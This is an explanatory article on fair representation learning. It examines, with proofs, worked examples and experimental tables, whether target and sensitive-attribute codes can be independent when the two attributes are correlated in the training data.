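# Can a model keep independent codes for a target and a sensitive attribute when the two are correlated in its training data?

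## Target codes, sensitive codes and what independence asks of them

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove information about a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, from data before a model uses the data to make a decision. It goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, who aimed to remove anything that identifies a person as a member of the protected group while keeping as much other information as possible. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) quotes this as the aim of the whole field. Deleting the gender column from a table does not achieve this aim, because occupation and working hours still reveal gender, and a photograph has no such column.

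One family of methods makes the model split what it learns into two codes. The target code, z_Y, represents the target attribute Y, the property to predict (say, an income above $50,000). The sensitive code, z_S, represents the sensitive attribute S, and the user discards it before making any decision. Discarding z_S helps only if z_Y contains none of the information in z_S, so these methods require the two codes to be statistically independent. But Y and S are usually correlated in the training data.

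### Encoders and codes

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes the two stages that a deep learning classifier usually has. An encoder turns the input, such as a table row or the pixels of a picture, into a list of numbers called the latent representation or latent code. A second stage turns the code into a prediction. Training determines what each number in the code stands for, without anyone deciding it in advance.

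A variational autoencoder (VAE) can train its encoder without any prediction task. For each input the encoder outputs the centre and the spread of a bell curve for every number in the code, the model draws a random code from those curves, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the draw. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}[q(z|x)\,||\,p(z)]$$

where x is the input and z the code. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the input well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises codes that stray from a fixed bell curve called the prior.

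In the two-code version, the encoder produces both z_Y and z_S. After training, the user deletes z_S or overwrites it with noise, then trains the decision-making classifier on what remains. If z_Y is independent of S, every prediction computed from z_Y alone is also independent of S. The advantage of working on the representation is that the user doesn't have to correct each classifier separately.

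### What the terms measure

Two variables are marginally independent if knowing one tells nothing about the other across the whole population. Mutual information measures the departure from this:

$$I(U;V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss shares one bit with an accurate report of it and none with a separate toss.

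The base-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people for whom Y = 1. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) reports that in Adult, a census dataset used throughout this literature, 31.0 per cent of the men and 11.3 per cent of the women earn above the threshold, a gap of 0.197. Men make up 67.3 per cent of the sample, and together these figures give a mutual information between gender and income class of about 0.037 bits. A small value in bits can therefore accompany a large difference between groups, since the rate for men here is nearly three times the rate for women.

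Conditional mutual information, I(U;V|W), measures how much information U and V give about each other once W is known, averaged over the values of W. *FADES* (Jang and Wang) proves that it is zero exactly when U and V are conditionally independent given W. Independence and conditional independence do not imply each other. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren, for example, but the two may be independent among children of the same age. Two coin tosses are independent, but once you know whether they matched, either toss determines the other.

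Two fairness criteria apply to predictions instead of codes. Demographic parity holds when the model predicts Y = 1 at the same rate in every group, and the parity gap is the difference between these rates. In a toy example from Wan and colleagues, a model predicts a high salary for 70 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a parity gap of 0.30. Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. The toy model also violates this criterion, because it correctly identifies 86 per cent of the men with high salaries but only 50 per cent of the women with high salaries.

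When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy equalised odds without satisfying demographic parity. A classifier that made no mistakes on Adult would satisfy equalised odds but have a parity gap of 0.197. A classifier that uses only a target code independent of gender has a parity gap of zero, so it cannot be free of mistakes on Adult.

### The Flexibly Fair VAE

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known two-code method, the Flexibly Fair VAE, which is designed to handle several sensitive attributes at once. Its sensitive code has one number per attribute, so a user can drop gender for one application and both gender and age for another. The encoder needs the sensitive labels in training but not afterwards.

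The method requires the sensitive code to be predictive and disentangled. It is predictive if each number in it has high mutual information with its own attribute, and disentangled if those numbers are independent of one another and of the rest of the code. Neither property is enough alone. For example, an encoder could make z_S a constant, which is independent of everything, and leave all the information about gender in the other code. Independence from z_S amounts to independence from S only if z_S captures S. The training objective is the usual VAE objective plus a reward for predictiveness, with weight α, and a penalty for dependence, with weight γ.

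Computing the dependence penalty directly is impractical, so Creager and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to estimate it:

1. The encoder produces codes for a small batch of inputs.
2. The program cuts each code into its parts and shuffles each part separately across the batch, so that one person's z_S ends up beside another person's remaining code. The shuffled codes contain the same parts in the same proportions, but any link between the parts is gone.
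3. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. Its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, and the average of that over real codes is the penalty.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to make the discriminator fail.

If a strong discriminator can do no better than chance, the parts are independent. The discriminator's strength matters because, as Zhao and Gordon point out, adversaries of limited capacity achieve only approximate parity.

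The rest of the code is not quite a target code in the sense above, because Creager and colleagues trained the encoder without the target label and only later fitted a classifier to predict it. Their predictiveness requirement therefore applies to S but not Y, and the objective encourages the encoder to keep information about the target only insofar as it helps reconstruct the input.

Their clearest result on correlated data used synthetic pictures. They resampled DSprites, a collection of white shapes on a black background, so that shape type correlated with horizontal position. They then deleted the number reserved for shape from the code and predicted position from what remained. The parity gap almost vanished with very little loss of accuracy, while the rival autoencoders narrowed it by at most about 0.05. The researchers concluded that the method separates sensitive factors "even in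 the challenging scenario where attributes and labels correlate".

They also measured how well the other five true properties of a picture predict its shape. The code that remained after the deletion predicted shape less well than those properties did, whereas a code that recorded position exactly would have predicted it equally well. This suggests that the deletion removed some information about position, unless the auditing classifier was too weak.

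The claims made for the Flexibly Fair VAE were more modest on real data. In Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 neighbourhoods, the model was generally more accurate than its rivals but did not beat them for every combination of attributes. On celebrity photographs, with heavy make-up as the target, neither it nor the rival method was consistently better, and for some subgroups it found no solution with a small parity gap. *README* (2020) argued that the model's sensitive code also picks up information about the target, because the sensitive attribute correlates with others in real data.

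### Orthogonal codes

Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, wanted to avoid adversarial training, which sometimes fails to converge. They use labels to train z_Y to predict Y and z_S to predict S. Ideally the mutual information between the codes would be zero, but they impose a geometric condition instead, which they call a "proxy for independence". The prior for each code is a bell curve centred on a fixed point, and the two points lie at right angles as seen from the origin. In two dimensions, the points are (1, 0) for z_Y and (0, 1) for z_S. They concede that treating Y and S as independent is "over-optimistic".

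Two codes can be orthogonal without being independent. For example, let z_Y be (t, 0) and z_S be (0, t), where t varies from person to person. The codes are orthogonal for everyone, but each determines the other. Sarhan and colleagues impose an even weaker condition, which fixes only the centres of the priors.

Their experiments support this. They paired the orthogonal priors with a second penalty, which pushes z_Y towards leaving a classifier of S as uncertain as possible, and then tested each without the other. On four of five datasets, neither the priors nor the penalty alone hid the sensitive attribute better than just training the model to predict both attributes. Their explanation was that orthogonality alone does not enforce independence, and Jang and Wang later raised the same objection to the method.

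With both ingredients in place, a classifier could predict gender from the target code on Adult with 68.26 per cent accuracy, against 67 per cent for always guessing the majority. This small gap is weak evidence that the code hides gender, because accuracy is a blunt test on this dataset. By Zhao and Gordon's figures, men are about 85 per cent of the high earners and 62 per cent of everyone else, so a classifier given only each person's true income class would still do best by guessing "man" every time. A target code could therefore contain all of Y, and so depend on S, without allowing a classifier to beat the majority guess.

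Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the split they introduced is still in use. *FairDRL-ST* (2025) divides the code of a mobility-prediction model into sensitive and non-sensitive parts. In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) attach separate task and sensitive branches to a pretrained image model and add noise to the sensitive one. They keep an orthogonality term but pair it with a direct penalty on statistical dependence between the task code and the sensitive labels. They describe exact independence as generally unattainable in practice. *CAD-VAE* (2025) goes beyond this two-way split and, like Jang and Wang's model, adds a third code for what the two attributes share.

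### How the correlation gets into the data

A correlation between Y and S can have quite different origins, and the same remedy does not suit them all.

Skewed sampling can make a target and a sensitive attribute correlate in training data. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's system for selecting parents for fraud audits disproportionately selected people without Dutch nationality. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same offence, fraud by foreigners was over-represented in the sample.

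In other cases the sample is sound but the labels are wrong. Another of Favier and colleagues' examples is a widely used American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same risk score.

Differences between groups can also be real. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays in which more men than women have the disease, whether for physiological or demographic reasons or because of past disparities in health care. A real difference may still be unjust, as it would be if it came from those disparities.

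Base rates alone cannot distinguish these three cases. Suppose that 40 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women would repay a loan. If the bank's records have lost 25 of those 40 women, the data show 15 of 75 women repaying, or 20 per cent. If the records are complete but wrongly mark 20 of the 40 as defaulters, the data again show 20 per cent. In another town, 20 per cent of women may really repay. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that opposing causal accounts can fit any training set equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge or ethical judgement from outside the data.

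The remaining source is features that carry information about both attributes. Jang and Wang give the examples of baldness, which is related to both hair colour and gender, and moustaches, which are related to both gender and rated attractiveness. Balancing the sample does not remove this overlap, because a moustache is still evidence of gender in a dataset where raters find equally many men and women attractive. Jones and Glocker describe a related medical case, in which referral policies differ by place, so patients are sent for ultrasound at different stages of a disease and the same condition looks different from group to group.

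### The recurring datasets

Four datasets come up again and again in the experiments.

- **CelebA** is a collection of celebrity photographs; UCF's *CelebA* page, at the University of Central Florida, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with labels for 40 attributes.
- **UTKFace**, from the research group AICIP, has over 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116, with age, gender and ethnicity labels that an algorithm estimated and a human annotator checked.
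- **Adult** draws on the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000, a threshold that Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, call arbitrary and to which measured accuracy and fairness are very sensitive.
- **COMPAS** covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years, although, as Fabris and colleagues stress, the labels record re-arrest and so depend on where and whom the police arrest.

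## The view that independent codes are impossible

A two-code method gives its encoder two goals. The codes should be predictive, with z_Y enough to recover Y and z_S enough to recover S, and they should be independent of each other. Jang and Wang argue that when Y and S correlate, "it is impossible to achieve both goals at the same time". Training on the labels pushes the output of a classifier that reads z_Y towards the true Y, and that of one that reads z_S towards the true S. If both classifiers succeed, their outputs correlate because the labels do, and independent codes cannot yield correlated outputs.

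They add that the argument also applies to methods that learn a single code and try to keep S out of it. This follows because a code from which Y can be recovered exactly also contains whatever information Y carries about S.

### From argument to proof

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, turns this argument into a proof. It states that no operation on a variable can increase the information it carries about another variable. Let Ŷ be the output of a classifier that sees only z_Y, and Ŝ the output of one that sees only z_S. Each classifier can lose information but cannot add any, so

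$$I(z_Y; z_S) \ge I(\hat{Y}; \hat{S})$$

If both classifiers are always right, then Ŷ = Y and Ŝ = S, and

$$I(z_Y; z_S) \ge I(Y; S)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the data, so a different architecture, a stronger penalty or longer training cannot change it. The result also holds for a VAE, whose codes are drawn at random. If the codes were independent, the left-hand side would be zero, which is impossible when the labels share any information and can be recovered exactly from the codes.

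Take 100 people with the following genders and incomes:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 10 |
| Women | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between gender and income is 0.6. If you know nothing about a person, their income class has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. If you know their gender, you can guess their income class with 80 per cent accuracy, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.72 bits. The two labels therefore share about 0.28 bits of information. If one code recovers gender and another recovers income class for all 100 people, the codes must share at least that much.

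The same limit applies to the shuffling test used to train the Flexibly Fair VAE. If the codes recover the labels, the test's discriminator can infer income from one code and gender from the other. The combinations "man, high income" and "woman, low income" make up 80 per cent of the real pairs of codes but only 50 per cent of the shuffled ones. A discriminator that classifies those two combinations as real and the others as shuffled is right 65 per cent of the time. The encoder can reduce that accuracy to chance only by making the codes less accurate. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) explains that to make the real and shuffled distributions match exactly, the encoder has to map inputs with different labels to the same region of the code space.

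The limit also affects how researchers score codes. *DisUnknown* (2021) describes a test on pictures of coloured shapes in which floor colour and wall colour, each with ten values, are correlated. The two colours share about 1.74 bits of information (ln 10 − ln 3 nats), as they would if each floor colour occurred with three equally likely wall colours. The test used the mutual information gap as its score, which is high when each attribute is visible in only one code. Even perfect encoders would score lower on these pictures than on uncorrelated ones, because a perfect code for floor colour also contains a lot of information about wall colour.

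### Why full supervision does not help

Funke, Vicol and colleagues proved the result in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), three years before Jang and Wang's paper. Earlier researchers had found that methods without labels fail to separate correlated attributes, and several had proposed labelling some of the data. Funke and colleagues showed that labelling all of it is not enough if the method still requires the codes to be independent.

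Their Proposition 3.1 uses entropy, H(Y), which is the number of bits needed to specify Y. A code determines Y exactly when I(z_Y; Y) = H(Y). In the notation used here, the proposition is:

$$\text{If } I(Y;S) > 0 \text{ and } I(z_Y;z_S) = 0, \text{ then } I(z_Y;Y) < H(Y) \text{ or } I(z_S;S) < H(S)$$

At least one code must therefore lose information about its own attribute. Training with labels doesn't change this, because the proposition applies to every pair of codes, however the encoder learned them.

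The proof is by contradiction and relies on interaction information, defined for three variables as I(U;V;W) = I(U;V) − I(U;V|W). This is the part of what U and V share that W accounts for. It can be negative: for two coin tosses and the fact of whether they matched, it is −1 bit. The definition extends to four variables in the same way. Funke and colleagues suppose that the labels share information, that the codes are independent and that each code determines its label. They then reason as follows:

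1. Once z_Y is known, Y is known too, so S has nothing left to reveal about it and I(Y;S|z_Y) = 0. Therefore z_Y accounts for everything that Y and S share. The same is true of z_S, and it follows that the four-way interaction information of Y, S, z_Y and z_S equals I(Y;S), which is positive.
2. For the same reason, I(Y;z_S|z_Y) = 0, so the interaction information of Y, z_Y and z_S equals I(Y;z_S), which cannot be negative. Since the codes are independent, however, the same quantity also equals −I(z_Y;z_S|Y), which cannot be positive. It must be zero.
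3. Computing the four-way quantity from this zero gives −I(Y;z_S|S), which is zero or less. This contradicts step 1.

The proof could end at step 2, which shows that z_S contains no information about Y. That is already a contradiction, because z_S determines S, and S does contain information about Y. This shorter proof is the data processing argument again.

Funke and colleagues also worked through a case in which every quantity has an exact formula. Two attributes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, the model observes them with some noise, and the codes are linear functions of the observations. With labels alone, the predictions accounted for 91.9 per cent of the variance in the attributes, compared with 69.8 per cent for the best codes with zero mutual information.

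Noise is not the main reason for the difference. If you repeat the calculation without noise, labels alone account for all the variance and independent codes account for 80 per cent. In general, without noise, independent codes account for a fraction (1 + √(1 − ρ²))/2 of the variance, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2 this is 99 per cent, so strict independence can rule out exact recovery and still lose very little of the variance.

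### Did earlier work demonstrate the impossibility?

The published version of *CAD-VAE* states that multiple works "have demonstrated" that fully fair disentanglement is "fundamentally impossible under realistic conditions", citing Jang and Wang's paper and *README*. The claim is correct if "fully fair disentanglement" means independent codes that recover both labels exactly, but neither citation supports it as strongly as "demonstrated" suggests.

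Jang and Wang list as one of their contributions a theoretical demonstration of the contradiction. In the main text they argue for it in prose, and the only numbered proposition is about conditional mutual information and conditional independence. The argument is sound for exact recovery, although it omits a step that follows from the data processing inequality. But they describe recovery as approximate, Ŷ ≈ Y, and don't say how close it has to be for the outputs to remain dependent.

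They make two further claims that the proof does not support. The first is that independent codes require both that Y and S are independent and that no feature carries information about both. But if Y and S are independent, the codes z_Y = Y and z_S = S are independent too, whatever the features are.

The second is that the conflict may make training unstable. Two goals can conflict and still have a stable compromise, so experiments are needed to tell whether this happens. Funke and colleagues trained five models per method on CelebA, and their results offer a little support. The mutual information gap was 0.506 ± 0.010 with labels alone and 0.455 ± 0.074 with an added independence penalty. Adversarial training itself does not seem to cause the wider spread, because a conditional version of the penalty, also trained against a discriminator, had a spread of only 0.007.

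*README* offers a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for each attribute's information, and an experiment, but no impossibility theorem. The experiment used the Flexibly Fair VAE on CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. A classifier given the sensitive code predicted attractiveness with 67.4 per cent accuracy, against 62.7 per cent for one given the rest of the code. This shows where one trained model stored its information, but not that every model must do the same, especially since this model's encoder was trained without the target labels.

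The model proposed in *README* also has this conflict. Its objective rewards the target code for predicting Y on its own and the sensitive code for predicting S on its own, and penalises any dependence between the two codes. The model also has a third code for what the attributes share, but Proposition 3.1 still applies to the first two. In the CelebA experiment, the target code predicted attractiveness with only 60.3 per cent accuracy, as one would expect if the penalties had removed target information from it.

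*CAD-VAE* cites two older works for its reasons why independent codes are impossible. It cites a 2018 paper by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on predicting recidivism for the claim that a model cannot keep every predictive cue while discarding all sensitive information. It cites a 1996 paper by Ron Kohavi, whose title describes a hybrid of two kinds of classifier, for the claim that some features influence both attributes. Jang and Wang cite the same two works as dataset references, to support the statement that many datasets contain discriminatory labels, and cite Kohavi again as the source of the Adult dataset. *CAD-VAE* seems to have repurposed these dataset references to support theoretical claims.

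Neither Jang and Wang nor the *CAD-VAE* preprint cites the proof by Funke and colleagues, although it would have been the natural one to cite.

### When recovery is imperfect

The proof's assumption of exact recovery fails on Adult, one of the field's standard datasets. The most accurate of the six methods that Jang and Wang compared on it predicted income correctly 85.1 per cent of the time.

The first inequality, I(z_Y;z_S) ≥ I(Ŷ;Ŝ), does not need that assumption. It holds for any classifiers, so codes whose predictions correlate are never independent. Random mistakes weaken the correlation without removing it. In the 100-person example, if each classifier is wrong about a randomly chosen tenth of the people, the predictions still have about 0.11 bits of mutual information. Noise in the input can strengthen the correlation. In Funke and colleagues' linear example, the model trained on labels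 alone made predictions that were more correlated than the data, because it used the correlation to make up for the noise.

A second inequality, which follows from the standard rules for splitting up mutual information, gives the trade-off in bits:

$$H(Y|z_Y) + H(S|z_S) \ge I(Y;S) - I(z_Y;z_S)$$

Here H(Y|z_Y) is the number of bits about Y that z_Y leaves unknown. In the example, independent codes must together leave at least 0.28 bits unknown. For the Adult dataset, the minimum is only 0.037 bits. A code that allows at most 85 per cent accuracy on income already leaves about 0.3 bits unknown, so we cannot use the inequality to work out how much further harm independence would do on this dataset.

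The minimum may also be out of reach. Suppose that in the 100-person example z_Y is the person's income class. An independent z_S can take three values: "man" for 10 men in each income class, "woman" for 10 women in each income class, and "unknown" for the remaining 30 high-income men and 30 low-income women. Each value is equally common in both income classes, so the codes are independent. But z_S gives the gender of only 40 people and leaves 0.6 bits unknown.

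This pair of codes satisfies the independence requirement but defeats its purpose, because z_Y is the income class itself and still allows anyone to guess gender with 80 per cent accuracy after the user has discarded z_S. If z_S instead recovers gender exactly, z_Y is independent of gender but must lose information about income. A fairness method needs z_Y to be the code that loses information, and Proposition 3.1 does not establish which code will.

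The 60 people marked "unknown" all belong to the two common combinations, high-income men and low-income women. Funke and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They resampled CelebA so that most men were smiling and most women were not, with a correlation of 0.8, and measured errors on validation photographs with the same correlation:

| Group | Errors with labels alone | Errors with labels and an independence penalty |
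|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% | 24% |
| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% |
| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% |

The penalty made the model much worse on the common combinations and better on the rare ones. The change had to go in this direction, because predictions can become independent only if they include the common combinations less often.

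### Which premise each rival view gives up

The proof requires each label to be recoverable from its own code alone, and the codes to be independent across the whole population, on data in which the labels correlate. Every proposal for getting around the result drops or changes one of these premises.

One group of researchers keeps independence, accepts that z_Y will recover Y imperfectly, and studies how much accuracy is lost. Funke and colleagues keep exact recovery and require independence only among people who share a value of an attribute. In the 100-person example, the codes z_Y = Y and z_S = S meet this requirement. Among the 50 high-income people, for instance, z_Y is the same for everyone, so z_S gives no further information about it.

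In Jang and Wang's model and in *CAD-VAE*, the classifier for Y takes both the shared code, z_R, and z_Y as input. The target code no longer has to recover Y by itself, so it can leave out whatever Y shares with S. A fourth approach uses information from outside the correlated sample and requires independence on a population where Y and S are unrelated. If each cell of the table held 25 people, I(Y;S) would be zero and the conflict would disappear.

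Requiring the codes to be independent within a group, such as recordings with the same activity label, can bring back the same conflict. Hu and Chen give the example of a model that learns one code for a person's activity and another for their identity from motion sensors. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user hardly ever walks briskly, so pace and identity are correlated even within that label. Hu and Chen extend Proposition 3.1 to show that if the codes must be independent within such a group, at least one has to lose some of the information that pace and identity share. Losing information about pace matters for predicting the activity, because brisk walking is the kind of walking that a model most easily confuses with running.

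## The view that independence can be had at a price in accuracy

Independence is easy to achieve if z_Y does not have to recover Y exactly. A constant code is independent, and on Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75 per cent of the time. Researchers who keep the independence requirement therefore ask how much more accurate than that baseline an independent code can be. They require z_Y to be independent of S itself, which is what a fairness method needs, and do not consider z_S.

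### A floor under the error rates

Zhao and Gordon proved the basic result for two groups and a yes-or-no target. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups sum to at least the base-rate gap:

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each group for whom Y = 1. The result covers every classifier that reads only an independent z_Y. The proof has three steps:

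1. Within a group, a false positive adds one person to the predicted positives and a false negative removes one. The group's predicted rate therefore differs from its base rate by no more than its error rate.
2. Under parity both groups have the same predicted rate, r. It follows that Err₀ ≥ |p₀ − r| and Err₁ ≥ |p₁ − r|.
3. The distance from p₀ to p₁ is no greater than the distance from p₀ to r plus the distance from r to p₁, so it is no greater than the sum of the error rates.

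If the two predicted rates differ, the path from p₀ to p₁ also includes the parity gap between them, so the bound falls by that amount. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for codes that still leak information about group membership. It subtracts the total variation distance between the two groups' codes, which is the largest difference in how often they fall into any one set. This distance measures what the best possible adversary could learn about group membership from the codes.

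On Adult, the floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is 0.197. A predictor that would otherwise classify everyone correctly can achieve parity by wrongly labelling 19.7 per cent of the women as high earners, which raises the women's rate to the men's 31.0 per cent. Women make up 32.7 per cent of the sample, so this misclassifies 6.4 per cent of everyone. Lowering the men's rate to 11.3 per cent instead would misclassify 19.7 per cent of the men, or 13.3 per cent of everyone. Both methods reach the floor, but the total number of mistakes is smallest when they all fall on the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error rate can hide a high one for a minority group.

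They then trained a network on Adult together with an adversary, a second network that tries to infer gender from the first one's last hidden layer. A higher weight on the adversary pushes the first network to hide gender better. The last column below is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Parity gap | Floor under the sum |
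|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The sum of the error rates is far above the floor in every row. Even without the adversary, it is 0.275, compared with the 0.197 that exact parity requires. The experiment is more useful for measuring how much accuracy is actually lost. With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the overall error rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.004 and added 3.5 points to the error.

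Accuracy fell only slightly at first because a real classifier is unsure about many people. For a predictor with perfect knowledge, every changed prediction is a new mistake. But suppose a woman has a 45 per cent chance of being a high earner, given her record. Changing her prediction from "low" to "high" raises the chance of a mistake only from 45 to 55 per cent. Changing the predictions for borderline cases like hers can close much of the parity gap. In the experiment, narrowing the gap by 0.157 added 0.020 to the sum of the error rates, about an eighth of what it would have added for a perfect predictor. The theorem sets a minimum for the total error, not for the increase, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose to parity if its error is already above that minimum.

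Zhao and Gordon also looked for a benefit of independence. They proved that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' codes, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Bringing the codes together should therefore help to equalise the error rates if the other two terms are small. On Adult, however, the difference hardly fell, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.106 with a weight of 5 and 0.112 with a weight of 50. They attribute this to noise and to differences between the best rules.

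### The price in bits

Mutual information gives a second version of the bound. Information about a pair of variables is at least as great as information about either one, and it splits into information about the first and information about the second once the first is known. If z_Y is independent of S, then

$$I(z_Y;Y) \le I(z_Y;Y,S) = I(z_Y;S) + I(z_Y;Y|S) = I(z_Y;Y|S) \le H(Y|S)$$

A code that is independent of the sensitive attribute S can carry at most H(Y|S) bits of information about the target Y, which is the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known. A perfect code would carry H(Y) bits, so the independent code loses at least H(Y) − H(Y|S) = I(Y;S). In the Adult dataset, 24.6 per cent of people are high earners, so H(Y) is about 0.80 bits. An independent code can keep at most 0.77 bits and loses at least 0.037.

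This bound turns out to be optimistic. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the exact minimum for inputs that determine both attributes. It is the base-rate gap multiplied by the entropy of the sensitive attribute:

$$H(Y|z_Y) \ge |p_0 - p_1| \cdot H(S)$$

For Adult this is 0.197 × 0.91, or 0.18 bits, about five times the simpler bound and 22 per cent of H(Y). Their proof constructs a code that loses exactly this much. On Adult it has three values, each equally common among men and women:

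| Code value | Share of each group | Men with this value | Women with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 11.3% | High earners | High earners |
| Middle | 19.7% | High earners | Low earners |
| Bottom | 69.0% | Low earners | Low earners |

The encoder assigns high-earning men at random to "top" or "middle", and low-earning women at random to "middle" or "bottom", in the proportions shown. The top and bottom values reveal a person's income class, but the middle value reveals it only to someone who also knows the person's gender, which the code hides. Guessing "high" for everyone in the middle is wrong only for the women there, who are 6.4 per cent of the sample. The code therefore also achieves the lowest error rate that parity allows.

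The difference between 0.18 and 0.037 bits arises because the code depends on gender within each income class, even though it is independent of gender across the whole population. Among high earners only men have the middle value, and among low earners only women do. This conditional dependence, I(z_Y;S|Y), is 0.14 bits, which accounts for the whole difference. The formula also shows that the independent z_S in the earlier 100-person example was the best possible, because with two equally common income classes and a gap of 0.6, every independent code leaves at least 0.6 bits of gender unknown.

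However, Adult's inputs do not determine income, and the exact formula does not carry over to noisy inputs. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that any algorithm would still incur the same quantity as additional loss. The case where gender is the only input contradicts this. The best prediction from gender leaves 0.767 bits of uncertainty about income class, and a constant code leaves 0.804, so independence adds 0.037 bits of loss, not 0.18.

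The simpler bound still holds. If the input X includes gender, we can replace H(Y|S) in the derivation with I(X;Y|S), which equals I(X;Y) − I(Y;S). An independent code then loses at least I(Y;S) bits of the input's information about the target.

The minimum loss of 0.037 bits is about a sixth of the information about income that an ordinary network captured. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the hidden layer of such a network, trained on Adult, held 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, compared with 0.202 and 0.068 for an adversarially trained network. Even the adversarial code held more information about gender than a person's true income class does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every code they tested was strictly suboptimal, since they estimate that an independent code could hold 0.628 bits about income. But part of the gap between the tested codes and that figure comes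 from the limits of the census records, which no algorithm could overcome.

### Codes that leak a little

A user may accept a code that carries a little information about S in return for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues plot each possible code by its information about Y and its information about S. They prove that the set of achievable points is convex, because an encoder can use one code for a random fraction of people and another code for the rest. On Adult, the three-valued code lies at one end of the useful range, with no information about gender and 0.62 bits about income. The income label lies at the other end, with 0.037 bits about gender and 0.80 bits about income. Mixtures of the two reach every point on the straight line between them. For classification, Zhao and colleagues proved only that the end points are optimal, so better compromises than these mixtures may exist.

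For numerical attributes and squared error they found the whole frontier. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and S, taken as positive, and let α be the share of the variance of S that the code reveals. After some rearrangement, their theorem limits the share of the variance of Y that the code can retain to

$$\left(\rho\sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\right)^2$$

for α between 0 and ρ². The limit is exact when the features follow bell curves. With no leakage the code retains 1 − ρ² of the variance, which for a correlation of 0.8 is 36 per cent. This is much less than the 80 per cent in Funke and colleagues' setting, where the two codes had to be independent only of each other and could divide the loss between them.

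The limit rises quickly if the code is allowed to leak a little information about S. At the same correlation, a code that reveals 1 per cent of the variance of S can retain 46 per cent of the variance of Y, and one that reveals 10 per cent can retain 68 per cent. The rise is this steep partly because leakage is measured as a share of variance, and a code that reveals 1 per cent of the variance of S has a correlation of 0.1 with S.

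When the correlation is weak, even a fully independent code loses little accuracy. In the Law School data (1,823 records of law students), Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply that a code independent of gender would lose about 3 per cent of the variance in undergraduate grades. But none of the four methods they tried captured much more than half of what an independent code could in principle retain.

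### Adding equalised odds

The three-valued code satisfies demographic parity but not equalised odds. A classifier that guesses "high" for the middle value labels 22 per cent of low-earning women as high earners, but none of the low-earning men. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no useful code can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns codes that have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same value of Y. The second condition is equalised odds applied to a code. Under that condition, each group's distribution of codes is a mixture of the same two ingredients, the codes of people with Y = 1 and the codes of people with Y = 0. Only the proportions differ, and they are the base rates. Subtracting one group's mixture from the other's gives

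$$P(z|S=0) - P(z|S=1) = (p_0 - p_1)\,\big[P(z|Y=1) - P(z|Y=0)\big]$$

Independence makes the left-hand side zero. Since p₀ and p₁ differ, the bracket must also be zero, so the code has the same distribution for every value of Y and is useless for predicting Y.

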